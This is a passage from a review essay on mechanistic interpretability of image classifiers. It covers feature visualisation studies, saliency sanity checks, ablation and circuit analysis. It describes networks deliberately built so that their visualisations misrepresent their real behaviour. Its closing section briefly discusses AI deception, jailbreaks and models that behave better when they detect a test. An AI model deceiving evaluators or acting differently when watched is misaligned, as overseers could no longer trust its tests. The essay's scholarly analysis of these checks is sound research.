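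In the first experiment, with ten participants, people chose correctly 82% of the time when the references were synthetic visualisations and 92% when they were photographs. Without references they were close to chance, so the new photographs alone didn't reveal the answer. People were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they were right. A second experiment with 23 participants confirmed the difference. When people saw only one strongly activating reference, the scores fell to 65% for synthetic visualisations and 73% for photographs.

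Experts did no better than lay people, and participants did only slightly better on units that looked easy to interpret than on randomly chosen ones. That small difference partly addresses the common complaint that published visualisations show only the best cases. But the researchers had chosen new photographs that produced extreme activations, to make the task as easy as possible.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports the larger study, which covered nine networks. The smallest, GoogLeNet, had 6.8 million weights and biases, and the largest, a ConvNeXt, had 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. For each network, the researchers drew 84 units at random and had 30 people judge each unit. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality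 checks.

With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. The networks' own accuracy on ImageNet varied much more, from about 60% to 85%, and had no visible relationship with these scores. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. With synthetic references, people did somewhat worse on the more accurate networks. The visualisation method may partly explain this, since earlier researchers had mostly tuned it for GoogLeNet. However, Zimmermann and his co-authors did adjust its main settings for each network.

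They also made the task harder for two networks by replacing the most extreme new photographs with slightly less extreme ones, from the 99th percentile of activation, while leaving the references unchanged. Scores dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic. This is probably the study's most important result, because it shows that people had understood what drives a unit to its highest values but understood much less about how it responds to ordinary pictures, which make up most of what the network processes.

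### Flaws in the test and newer versions

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* tested whether people do well on this task by elimination. It replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about what the unit detects. People should then have had to guess, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a transformer, because they could still use the weakly activating references to rule out the wrong answer. In the original study, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and the transformer 80%. The transformer therefore exceeded its new baseline by 26 or 27 points, compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

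The correction reverses one small difference between two models but does not change the main result, because the more accurate network has no clear advantage in interpretability under either ranking.

Colin's team replaced the choice with a clicking task, so participants could not succeed by eliminating a wrong answer. Participants saw pictures that activated a feature, with the active regions marked, and then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new picture. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six transformers. On a scale where chance is 50, the standard transformer trained on labels scored 86, CLIP 79.7 and DINOv2, trained without labels, 71. Interpretability did not correlate significantly with accuracy, although with only six models the study could have missed even a fairly strong correlation. In a separate task, people were most confident when describing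 DINOv2's features, which had the lowest clicking score, so confidence seems to be a poor measure of how well people understand a feature.

Zimmermann and his co-authors estimated that such experiments on all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Several groups have therefore automated the judgement. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposes an "in-silico" version of the choice task. In 2024 Zimmermann and two colleagues replaced the participants with a measure of visual similarity between pictures. According to Colin's team, the measure's scores correlated with people's, and most of the differences between models came from a minority of very uninterpretable units.

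Some automated results disagree with the human ones. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which checked its measures against more than 218 participants, found that transformers and smaller, less accurate CNNs were usually less interpretable. This suggests that more accurate CNNs tend to be more interpretable. The measures often did better than the participants, which makes them useful for finding patterns, but a pattern that only the program can detect doesn't make a unit interpretable to people.

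### Saliency maps that barely depend on the network

Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a label, can also look convincing without being informative. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested them in two ways. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, working back from the output, and they compared a normally trained network's maps with those of a network trained on randomly assigned labels. A map that explains what the network has learned should change in both tests.

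Maps based on the plain gradient, which measures how much each pixel affects the score, passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation did not, because its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. The researchers point out that an edge detector, which has no training, produces very similar pictures.

Two other methods gave mixed results. One of them multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. For example, part of a handwritten digit might have the pixel values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0.

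| | Gradient | Pixel × gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 3, −2, 1, −4, 5 | 0, 0, 1, −4, 0 |
| Random weights | −1, 4, 2, 3, −2 | 0, 0, 2, 3, 0 |

Both maps highlight the third and fourth pixels because every other pixel is zero. A viewer sees the digit in both, although the signs and relative sizes have changed. Adebayo and colleagues found the same pattern. The maps still looked right, but when the researchers included the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately.

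These results also affect Zeiler and Fergus's method, which Guided Backpropagation builds on. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and others, who found that both methods seem to partly reconstruct the input picture. A clear dog's face in a deconvolution may therefore come more from the photograph than from the unit.

Later researchers have qualified the tests. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome depends on how one randomises the weights. When the maps weren't multiplied by pixel values, every method it tried that leaves the gradients unaltered responded to the randomisation. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) summarises work by Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld showing that the result also depends on the data. They concluded that researchers shouldn't rank saliency methods by this test alone, but they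 didn't reject such checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) responded to the checks by modifying the pixel-times-gradient method, which made its maps much more sensitive to the weights.

Failing the test is strong evidence against a method, because a map that doesn't depend on the weights can't explain them. A method should at least pass, but its map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

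### Visualisations detached from normal behaviour

Feature visualisations do depend on the weights, but they can mislead in another way. A synthetic image is unlike any photograph, so a network could process the two differently. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks that do this. One of their circuits makes a unit respond to feathers in photographs, while its visualisation shows a doughnut.

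The circuit uses an existing feather unit F, an existing doughnut unit D, and an added classifier E that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic pictures. With a large constant such as 100, it works like this:

| Input | E | B = relu(D − 100E) | C = relu(F − 100(1 − E)) | A = B + C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 1 | 0 | F | F |
| Synthetic picture | 0 | D | 0 | D |

Gradient ascent starts from noise, which doesn't look like a photograph either, so the whole process follows the doughnut path. When the researchers replaced all the visualisations in InceptionV1's last layer this way, its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method needs no classifier. It adds units that are inactive on every photograph but become active at the very high activations that visualisations reach. This gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same visualisation without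 changing the network's accuracy.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit, and the researchers acknowledge that the scenario may rarely be plausible. So they also compared how unmodified networks process visualisations and photographs of the same class, and found that the two take largely different paths through the layers. They conclude that visualisations don't explain how networks process natural images, but still consider them a useful tool.

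That conclusion seems too strong for Borowski's results. The visualisations raised the accuracy of people's predictions about photographs from near chance to 82%, which couldn't have happened if they had nothing to do with how InceptionV1 handles photographs. But the benefit almost vanished in the harder version of the task, which suggests that the visualisations explain only extreme responses. Looking at photographs as well is a simple safeguard, since a few pictures of feathers would show that the doughnut interpretation is wrong.

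*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) introduces a new way to visualise autoencoder features. Four people and two AI models rated pictures of 100 features from this method and two existing ones, without knowing which method had produced each picture, and all six preferred the new method. Clearer pictures are easier to describe, but the ratings don't measure whether those descriptions predict how the features respond to photographs.

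### Features that take up unequal shares

A list of features can also be misleading because of what it leaves out. Lampinen and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Each network had to answer an easy question, whether a particular input was 1, and a hard one, whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1. The networks answered both perfectly on new data, and each answer had its own output, so the two features were equally important to the task.

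The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer's activations each feature accounted for. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports over 50% for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one. The most prominent patterns in the layer reflected only the easy feature, so someone who looked only at those patterns would conclude that the network computed only that feature.

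As with the rescaled units in an earlier section, the next layer's weights can make up for the difference in variance. Suppose one unit is 3 or −3 depending on the easy feature, and another is 1 or −1 depending on the hard one. Their variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature accounts for 90% of the total variance. If the next layer multiplies the first unit by 1 and the second by 3, they have equal influence.

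Learning the easy feature first caused part of the imbalance, since training the networks on the hard feature first reduced it but didn't eliminate it. This makes it more plausible that training order caused the differences between Mutlu's equally accurate CNNs. The researchers also trained CNNs to name the colour, texture and shape of objects in pictures. At the last pooling layer, colour had the largest share in CNNs without skip connections, while shape had the largest share in ResNets, which have skip connections, even though shape was the hardest to learn. These results changed when the pictures contained more objects or the answers were yes or no, so they aren't fixed properties of either design.

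Such imbalances distort comparisons between networks. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. The imbalances could also affect sparse autoencoders, because an autoencoder that leaves out a feature with 5% of the variance increases its reconstruction error by at most 5% of the variance and reduces its sparsity penalty.

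Lampinen's team considers the objection that "bias" is the wrong word, since the shares reflect real differences between the features. They reply that the analyses are biased whatever we call the representations. They also describe an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The right information is present at every step, but only someone with the key can read it. A network could therefore in principle compute something systematic through representations that look meaningless. Such calculations are usually too slow to be practical, which may be one reason trained networks have simpler representations.

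The researchers don't conclude that looking inside is futile. The easy feature that dominates the layer does determine one of the outputs. The hard feature could also be found, since adding a small multiple of its direction to the activations reversed the network's output for the hard question without changing its output for the easy one. But the researchers knew which direction to look for because they had chosen the task. In a network trained on photographs, one way to notice an overlooked feature is to check whether the features already found account for everything the network can do.

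## Intervening on units and weights

A unit can correlate with a concept, and even with a label, without affecting the network's decision. Suppose a scene classifier has a bed unit and a lamp unit, and computes its "bedroom" score as 2 × bed + 0 × lamp. Most bedrooms contain lamps, so the lamp unit is more active on bedrooms than on other scenes. A linear probe could therefore use it to predict the label, even though it has no effect on the network's bedroom score. A unit's effect is harder to see in a deep network, where it influences the scores through thousands of paths, some of which may cancel out.

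Researchers test for this by ablation. They switch a unit off, usually by setting its whole activation map to zero, and measure what the network can no longer do. Here, setting the lamp unit to zero leaves every bedroom score unchanged, but setting the bed unit to zero removes the score.

### Selective units and important units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the units that respond most clearly to one class are also the ones that matter most. They measured each unit's class selectivity:

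selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on its preferred class, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 4/8, or 0.5. A unit that is active only on cats has a selectivity of 1.

They then ablated units and recorded how much the network's test loss rose. In a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units barely changed the loss. In an 11-layer CNN trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In ResNet-50, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others.

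Pooling the layers could by itself produce a negative correlation between selectivity and ablation damage, because selectivity rises with depth and ablations in early layers do more damage. When Morcos and colleagues computed the correlation layer by layer, most of the negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship.

They concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading, and that such units may even harm a network. They acknowledged that they measured selectivity for classes rather than features, and the two can differ a lot. For example, a unit that detects legs might have an average activation of 5 on five of ten classes and 0 on the rest. Its selectivity would be only 0.38, although a person could easily understand it.

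In the same experiments, Morcos and colleagues compared networks that memorise with networks that learn a general rule. They trained some networks on partly random labels, as in the earlier random-label experiments, and then removed units one after another in random order. The memorising networks lost training accuracy sooner. A network that stores separate facts about thousands of pictures uses more of its capacity, so any given unit is more likely to hold information the network uses. Adding random noise to all the units had a similar effect, so the difference doesn't depend on the natural basis.

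The pattern also appeared without random labels. Of 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same design, the five that did best on new pictures withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Across another 192 networks with varied training settings, the correlation between robustness to ablation and test accuracy was 0.914. This link between accuracy and a network's internals is strong but rather coarse. It separates good training settings from bad ones on a simple data set, but does not show what any unit detects.

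### Damage that an average hides

Removing a unit that matters a great deal to a few classes will barely change the average accuracy over hundreds of classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Bolei Zhou's team therefore measured the loss in accuracy for each class. When they removed a unit that responds to beds from the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places365, overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms.

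The test set had 200 pictures of each of 365 scenes, so the overall drop is the average of the class drops. The 23-point drop on youth hostels lowers overall accuracy by 23/365, or 0.06 points, and the 15-point drop on bedrooms lowers it by 0.04. Even if the network went from recognising every youth hostel to recognising none, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.27 points. Removing another unit, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points.

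Erasing a single unit in the three layers the team plotted never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. But for more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, it lowered the accuracy of at least one class by over ten points. With 365 classes, almost any disturbance will produce a large change in at least one, so the team also rotated the layer, as in the rotation experiment, and erased random directions instead of units. In both AlexNet and ResNet18, erasing a random direction reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class less than erasing a unit did.

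Zhou's team confirmed Morcos's finding that removing more selective units does less damage to overall accuracy, and also found that it does more damage to the class each unit affects most. Morcos's measurements therefore don't support the view that selective units are unimportant.

Zhou's team also tested whether a unit's label predicts which class is damaged most when the unit is removed. Using the units of three AlexNets, they trained a simple classifier to predict that class from how well the unit matched each concept. On units from two other AlexNets with different random starting weights, it predicted the right class out of 365 for 38.7% of units. Random guessing would be right for about 0.3%, though always choosing the most commonly damaged class might do better. The labels are far from a complete account of what removing a unit damages, but their predictive value carries over to networks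 that weren't used to train the classifier.

Even the average accuracy for a single class can hide damage that affects only some of its images. When researchers removed a unit in InceptionV1 that detects heads and necks facing right, the network misclassified animals that faced right. If an animal faces right in half of its pictures and left in the other half, accuracy for that animal could drop by the same amount whether the network became slightly worse on all the pictures or much worse on half of them.

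Some units may have no detectable role. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units mattered for most classes, others only for particular classes, and a few for none.

### Removing or keeping a class's most important units

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau and his co-authors extended these tests to groups of units. They used a VGG-16 network trained on Places365, with 512 units in its last convolutional layer. For each scene, they ranked the units by how much removing each one alone reduced the network's accuracy on that scene. They did this using training pictures and ran the final tests on different pictures, so the ranking couldn't just reflect quirks of the test set.

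The four most important units for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows the results of removing or keeping the top units. The middle column is the network's accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from all other scenes, with the two groups weighted equally. A network that never predicted "ski resort" would score 50%.

| Units in the last convolutional layer | Ski resort or not | All 365 scenes |
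|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Without the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing only the top four units lowered accuracy to 64.0%. The results for other scenes were similar. On average, removing a scene's top 20 units reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0%, and removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

The third row, where only the 20 units are kept, shows that they provide most of what this layer contributes to recognising ski resorts. The second row alone would leave open the possibility that removing any 20 units confuses the network about ski resorts. The 20 units still rely on the twelve convolutional layers beneath them, which were left intact.

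In this network, the units that mattered for many kinds of scene also matched recognizable concepts better than those that mattered for one or none. This fits the idea that a tree detector is useful because many kinds of scene contain trees, and it explains why a measure of preference for a single class would miss such units.

Bau and his co-authors ran similar tests on a network that generates pictures. Removing 20 tree units from a church-scene generator eliminated more than half of the tree pixels, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had covered. Switching on 20 door units added doors in plausible places, such as where a window had been, but not in the sky. The units influence the generated image, but their effect depends on the surrounding activations, so "door unit" is only a partial description.

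### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

Ablation can show that a unit matters, but not how the network computes its activation. To study how, researchers look at *circuits*, which are sets of units and the weights between them that together carry out an identifiable computation. Olah's team found one in InceptionV1, where a unit that detects cars gets its largest weights from units that detect wheels, windows and car bodies.

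In *Curve Detectors*, the most thorough study of this kind, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examine the ten curve detectors in one of InceptionV1's early layers. They chose curves because curves are only slightly more complicated than edges, which nearly everyone agrees CNNs detect, and because a program can draw as many curves as an experiment needs.

To measure tuning curves, the researchers took pictures that activate one of the units, rotated them in small steps, and recorded the activations of all ten units. Each unit's response rises and falls around its preferred angle, and as one unit's response falls, another's rises. The researchers also drew artificial curves of many orientations and radii. The best ones activated a unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, and colour and brightness made little difference. Drawings of sharp angles produced weaker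 responses, which grew as the researchers rounded the corners, so the units respond to curvature and not just to any line at the right slant.

Top-nine lists leave out weak activations, so Cammarata hand-sorted more than 800 pictures covering one unit's whole activation range, without seeing the activations. Pictures he labelled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total activation. Much of the other 45% came from pictures where he had seen no suitable curve. When the researchers traced these activations back to the previous layer, they found that many of the pictures contained faint curves. He may well have missed them, since he reported afterimages from staring at so many curves. But the researchers used the network's own weights to overrule his labels, so the labels are no longer an independent check.

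In the drawings, barely visible changes in orientation or radius could also shift a unit's activation by several standard deviations, which the name "curve detector" doesn't suggest. The name describes the unit's general behaviour well, but not its response to every curve.

### Reading and rewriting the weights

The curve units get their input from units that detect lines and simpler curves. As a simplified example of how the weights combine these inputs, suppose that line detectors at three neighbouring positions indicate whether a line is rising, level or falling. An arch rises on the left, is level in the middle and falls on the right. To detect an arch, we give a weight of 1 to the direction that matches it at each position and −1 to the other two.

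| Picture | Left | Middle | Right | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | rising | level | falling | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| Arch that flattens out | rising | level | level | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Straight line | level | level | level | −1 + 1 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Bowl | falling | level | rising | −1 + 1 − 1 = −1 | 0 |

Anyone given only the nine weights could work out that the unit detects arches. The real circuit works on the same principle, with positive weights for lines that run along the curve at each position. In the photographs, too, imperfect curves activated the unit weakly, and curves facing the wrong way gave the most negative values before the ReLU. The ten units use nearly the same pattern of weights at different rotations, so understanding one explains most of the other nine.

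Cammarata, Goh and colleagues used this account to build their own curve detectors in *Curve Circuits* (2021). They wrote a short program that sets the weights of several hundred units over five layers without copying the trained weights. The handmade units respond much like the originals to drawn curves of various radii and orientations. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* adds that the team inserted the handmade part into a trained model.

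Building units by hand is a much harder test than naming them, because a vague description can't generate working weights. But a good match on drawn curves doesn't show how much accuracy the network would keep on photographs. The handmade units cope less well with changes in colour and texture, so using them would probably lower accuracy. A fair measure of the loss compares the network's accuracy with its own curve units, with the handmade ones and with neither. If removing the curve units hardly lowers accuracy, a small loss after the replacement is only weak evidence that the handmade units work.

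The curve circuit is the clearest counterexample to the non-disclosure argument. Cammarata and colleagues learned from the network's structure how it computes part of its function, well enough to compute something similar by other means. But the circuit contains about 50,000 weights, less than 1% of InceptionV1's 6.8 million, and the ten units are about one in 700 of the network's units. The researchers expected the work to take a week, and it took months. Even at one month for every ten units, covering the whole network this way would take almost 60 years.

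They reply that they understood the basics of the curve family at first glance and spent the months on details. This is probably true of curves, but curves are a favourable case because their units lie close to the input and all ten repeat one pattern. According to *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, the number of polysemantic units in the later layers limited the early circuit work there.

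### Does ablation measure the missing information?

Later layers are trained on the activations that ordinary pictures produce. If an ablation gives them values they would never otherwise receive, accuracy may fall because the input is unusual rather than because information is missing.

How serious this is depends on the replacement value. Morcos and colleagues found that setting a unit to its average did significantly more damage in their CIFAR-10 networks than setting it to zero. A plausible reason is that many ReLU units are inactive most of the time. The curve unit that Cammarata examined is active in only 11% of cases. If a curve unit has the value 10 at one position in ten and 0 everywhere else, its average is 1. Setting it to 1 everywhere amounts to adding a faint curve at every position in every picture, whereas setting it to 0 leaves most positions unchanged.

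For other units, zero is the less natural replacement value. Suppose a unit's value is 4 on half the pictures and 6 on the other half, and the next layer's response depends only on whether that value is above or below 5. Replacing the value with 5 removes the distinction and stays close to normal values, but replacing it with 0 puts every picture far below 5. In *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) choose the constant that least harms the model's performance. They report that this leads to smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier ablation methods.

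*Causal scrubbing* describes another solution, which is to replace activations only where a hypothesis implies the change shouldn't matter. For example, suppose our hypothesis is that the arch unit depends only on the directions of three lines. We can then replace one picture's line activations with those from another picture whose lines have the same three directions, so each value comes from a real picture. If the hypothesis is right, the unit should respond as before. A drop in performance counts against the hypothesis.

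Strange inputs can't easily explain the main results on scene classifiers, though. Zhou's team found that removing a random set of units hardly affected a class, even though this is just as artificial as removing the units most important to it. Removing a unit also tends to harm classes that fit its label, as with beds and youth hostels, and there is no reason to expect general disruption in the later layers to be so specific.

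### When other units can do the same job

A unit may be useful and still leave no trace when researchers remove it, because another unit can do the same job. Suppose two units both have the value 1 when a picture shows a bed, and the next layer computes

relu(bed₁ + bed₂) − relu(bed₁ + bed₂ − 1)

With both units, the result is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. With only one, it is 1 − 0 = 1. Removing either unit therefore makes no difference, but removing both reduces the result to 0. The network has not adapted to the loss, since its weights stay the same and the spare copy was already there before the removal.

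Training can encourage such copies. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on random labels with dropout, switching off 10% to 30% of the units at each step. The networks withstood the removal of up to about the same share of units after training, then deteriorated quickly, as we would expect if they had stored just enough copies to compensate for dropout.

Training can also shift the dependence on single units from one layer to another. When Zhou's team trained AlexNet with dropout on the last convolutional layer, removing single units there reduced accuracy on any one class much less. Single units in the layer before it became more important. A researcher who tested only the last layer would have underestimated how much the network depends on specialised units.

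The usual remedy is to remove units in groups. In the AlexNet trained on scenes, Zhou's team repeatedly removed the unit whose loss would lower accuracy on a given class most. Accuracy on the class fell by 28 points on average after five removals and by more than 40 after ten. This procedure can still overlook exact copies, because removing the first of the two bed units has no effect and so gives no reason to choose it. Keeping a few units and removing the rest works better for such copies, since either bed unit is enough by itself.

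Engineers who compress networks often remove many units and then recover the overall accuracy by retraining what is left. This shows that a network can reach that accuracy without those units, but the original network may still have depended on them.

### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

A more awkward problem is that there are two explanations, one for each bed unit, if we define an explanation as the smallest circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour. No test of the outputs gives us a reason to prefer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues examine whether several different circuits can explain the same behaviour equally well.

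The ambiguity in the bed example is harmless because one description, "there are two copies, and either is enough", covers both circuits. We can confirm this description by removing the units separately and together. The problem was the definition, which required the smallest circuit and so left out half of the mechanism.

One circuit can also have several interpretations. If A and B are always 0 or 1, we can describe relu(A + B − 1) as "both are present", as the product of A and B, or as the smaller of the two. All three descriptions agree on every such input. But if we set A and B to 0.5 by hand, the unit gives 0, while the product is 0.25 and the smaller value is 0.5. Intervening can therefore distinguish between some interpretations that ordinary inputs can't. If the network never produces such values, though, it isn't clear that the difference matters for understanding how it handles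 photographs.

Researchers disagree about which hypotheses these tests can tell apart. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the method can't distinguish hypotheses that always give the same outputs. A comment on the post replies that this isn't true in general. If a hypothesis spells out the steps of Quicksort but the model uses Mergesort, exchanging intermediate values would expose the error. The hypothesis has to be detailed enough to describe those values, so one with a single step from the input to a sorted list could not fail in this way.

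There are two competing descriptions of the curve units. Gorton's sparse autoencoders added features to fill the gaps between the ten units, while *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes the same curves with a single block of directions that covers every orientation. The direction of the activations within the block gives the curve's orientation, so there is no need for a separate feature for each range of orientations. The block also contains a pattern that repeats every 180 degrees, which would explain why some units respond to opposite orientations.

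These descriptions divide the layer into different numbers of parts but make similar predictions about which curves will activate it. More than one description can pass the tests, but a random set of units of the same size would normally fail them, so not all circuits are equally good.

### Automated circuit discovery

Studying curve circuits by hand took months, which led researchers to look for circuits automatically. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) removes weights from a network while trying to keep the response of one chosen unit the same. Applied to a unit in AlexNet that detects concentric circles, the method found separate sets of weights for arcs at different rotations, but a shared set for arcs of different sizes at the same rotation. Similarly, manual work on InceptionV1 found that each curve unit responds most strongly to one orientation but responds to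 a wide range of radii.

The paper includes a useful check on whether the results are arbitrary. After extracting circuits for patches of dogs and patches of metal, the researchers mixed the two groups, split them at random and extracted a circuit for each half. The two circuits were very similar. The method therefore finds similar circuits for two samples of the same kind of picture, although another method might still find different ones.

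Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, search a ResNet-50 for the circuits involved in a single picture. They score how strongly units in different layers are connected and build each circuit by following the strong connections. This scales much better than inspecting weights by hand, but one example picture yielded 20 circuits, and somebody still has to establish what each of them does and whether the label depends on it.

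Sparse autoencoders allow a similar search over directions instead of units. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* describes how to ablate one feature, find the direction in the next layer that changes most, and match it to the most similar feature in that layer. It uses such circuits to trace connections between branches with the same filter size in successive layers.

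An experiment on vision transformers shows how hard it can be to say where a circuit ends. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) ablated every feature outside a circuit, and the circuit alone did no better than a random one of the same size. The researchers then restored the other features, starting with the most active. Restoring 3% of them recovered about half of the network's original output on the measure they used, and restoring 4% recovered 98%. With a random circuit, the output didn't recover however many of the other features they restored. The circuit was therefore necessary but not sufficient, and anyone who tested it only in isolation would have wrongly dismissed it.

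## How the dispute bears on the case for interpretability research

Cammarata's team spent months on ten curve detectors and explained less than 1% of one network's weights. The usual argument for spending effort in this way has four premises:

1. A network's good performance on a test doesn't determine how it computes its answers.
2. Networks that compute their answers differently may also behave differently outside the test, in ways that matter to people.
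3. People can study the internal computation at a tolerable cost.
4. What they find can change a decision, such as whether to use the network at all.

### What the work on image classifiers supports

The evidence on convolutional networks most strongly supports the claim that a network's performance doesn't determine how it computes its outputs. Rotating a layer of AlexNet removed most of its concept detectors, yet later layers could undo the rotation and produce the same labels. Mutlu's CNNs matched in accuracy even though their layers differed. The algebra behind the rotation is the same for images and text, so this conclusion isn't limited to image networks.

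There is also good evidence that hidden differences between networks matter outside the test, but it supports more testing just as well as it supports interpretability research. D'Amour and colleagues ran additional tests on 50 ResNets that did equally well on ordinary photographs and found that they performed differently on pixelated ones. Examining a network's internals is worth the extra effort mainly where more testing won't help. Testing may fail because nobody has thought of the cue that the network relies on, such as a chest drain, or because the system can tell a test from ordinary use and behaves better during the test. Image classifiers offer little evidence about systems that react to being tested.

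The work required depends on how much one wants to know. Many laboratories have the resources to get human ratings of every unit in GoogLeNet, but few have the resources to trace the weights behind every unit, as Cammarata's team did for ten units.

The experiments on CNNs provide little evidence for or against the premise about decisions, because the researchers had no decisions to make. Suppose a hospital can choose between two networks with 90% accuracy, and an inspection shows that one of them detects chest drains. The hospital can then buy the other. If both networks detect drains and the hospital will use one of them regardless, the finding is still true but does not affect the hospital's decision.

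### Olah's three claims

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, argued that the internal computation is easier to study than most people assume. They compared their work on InceptionV1 to early microscopy and made three claims, which they called speculative:

- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously.
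- Similar features and circuits form in different networks.

They modelled the list on three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of them, but his account of how cells form was badly wrong.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" describes some features that the researchers hadn't expected. One family of units responds to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which helps to locate the edge of an object against a blurred background. Finding unexpected features somewhat eases the worry that people only find the concepts they look for. The paper also traces a circuit for dogs' heads through four layers. Separate pathways for heads facing left and right inhibit each other, and later units respond to either direction. The network could have detected dogs more simply by responding to eyes, fur and snouts in any arrangement.

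Polysemantic units were the main obstacle. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider separately. For example, InceptionV1 had a unit that detected cars, but the next layer spread the car feature over units that mostly detected dogs.

Gorton's later work on mixed units supports the claim that features correspond to directions. But Leask found that such directions in language models can be split into smaller parts, which makes it harder to call them fundamental.

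The claim that different networks learn similar features has the most effect on how much work interpretability research requires. If it holds, a catalogue of one network's features would help researchers understand the next. If it doesn't, they would have to concentrate on a few important networks and hope that these stop changing every year. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and the fine-against-smooth detectors in four networks, but described this evidence as anecdotal. The comparisons of separately trained CNNs suggest that a catalogue would save only part of the work on each new network.

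Under the scientific standard of success in *Zoom In*, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when they edit its weights. Meeting that standard would show that people can study the inside of a network, but it would not settle what they should do with the results.

### Amodei on the risks of opacity

Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he argues that many of the risks of advanced AI arise because nobody understands how the models work.

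His main example is deception. Developers can test a model for it by talking to the model, but he compares this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may help, but developers can't rely on it. He gives other examples too. Developers discover "jailbreaks", inputs that get around a model's safeguards, only by trying them, and seeing inside the model might let them block jailbreaks systematically. Lenders can't use opaque models for mortgage decisions where the law requires an explanation.

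Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would have a high chance of revealing a wide range of problems. He expected interpretability to reach this point within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He also thought extremely capable systems might arrive in 2026 or 2027, so he described the situation as a race.

His evidence that findings can change decisions comes from an exercise at Anthropic in which one team deliberately trained a flaw into a model and other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is much closer to a practical decision than anything in the curve-detector work. But those teams might also have succeeded without the tools, so a fair test would compare teams with and without them.

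### Building interpretable models instead

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) accepts that opaque models are dangerous but rejects the usual response of explaining them afterwards. She argues that people should build models they can understand from the start.

Her objection to explanations is partly logical. An explanation that matched the original model everywhere could replace it, so any explanation that is useful alongside the model must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, users can't tell which 10% of the explanations are wrong.

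An explanation can also match a model's predictions and still misdescribe how it makes them. Suppose a model predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using only age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data sets Rudin worked with, so a second model that uses race could imitate the predictions fairly well. Someone who treated the second model as an explanation of the first could wrongly conclude that the first uses race.

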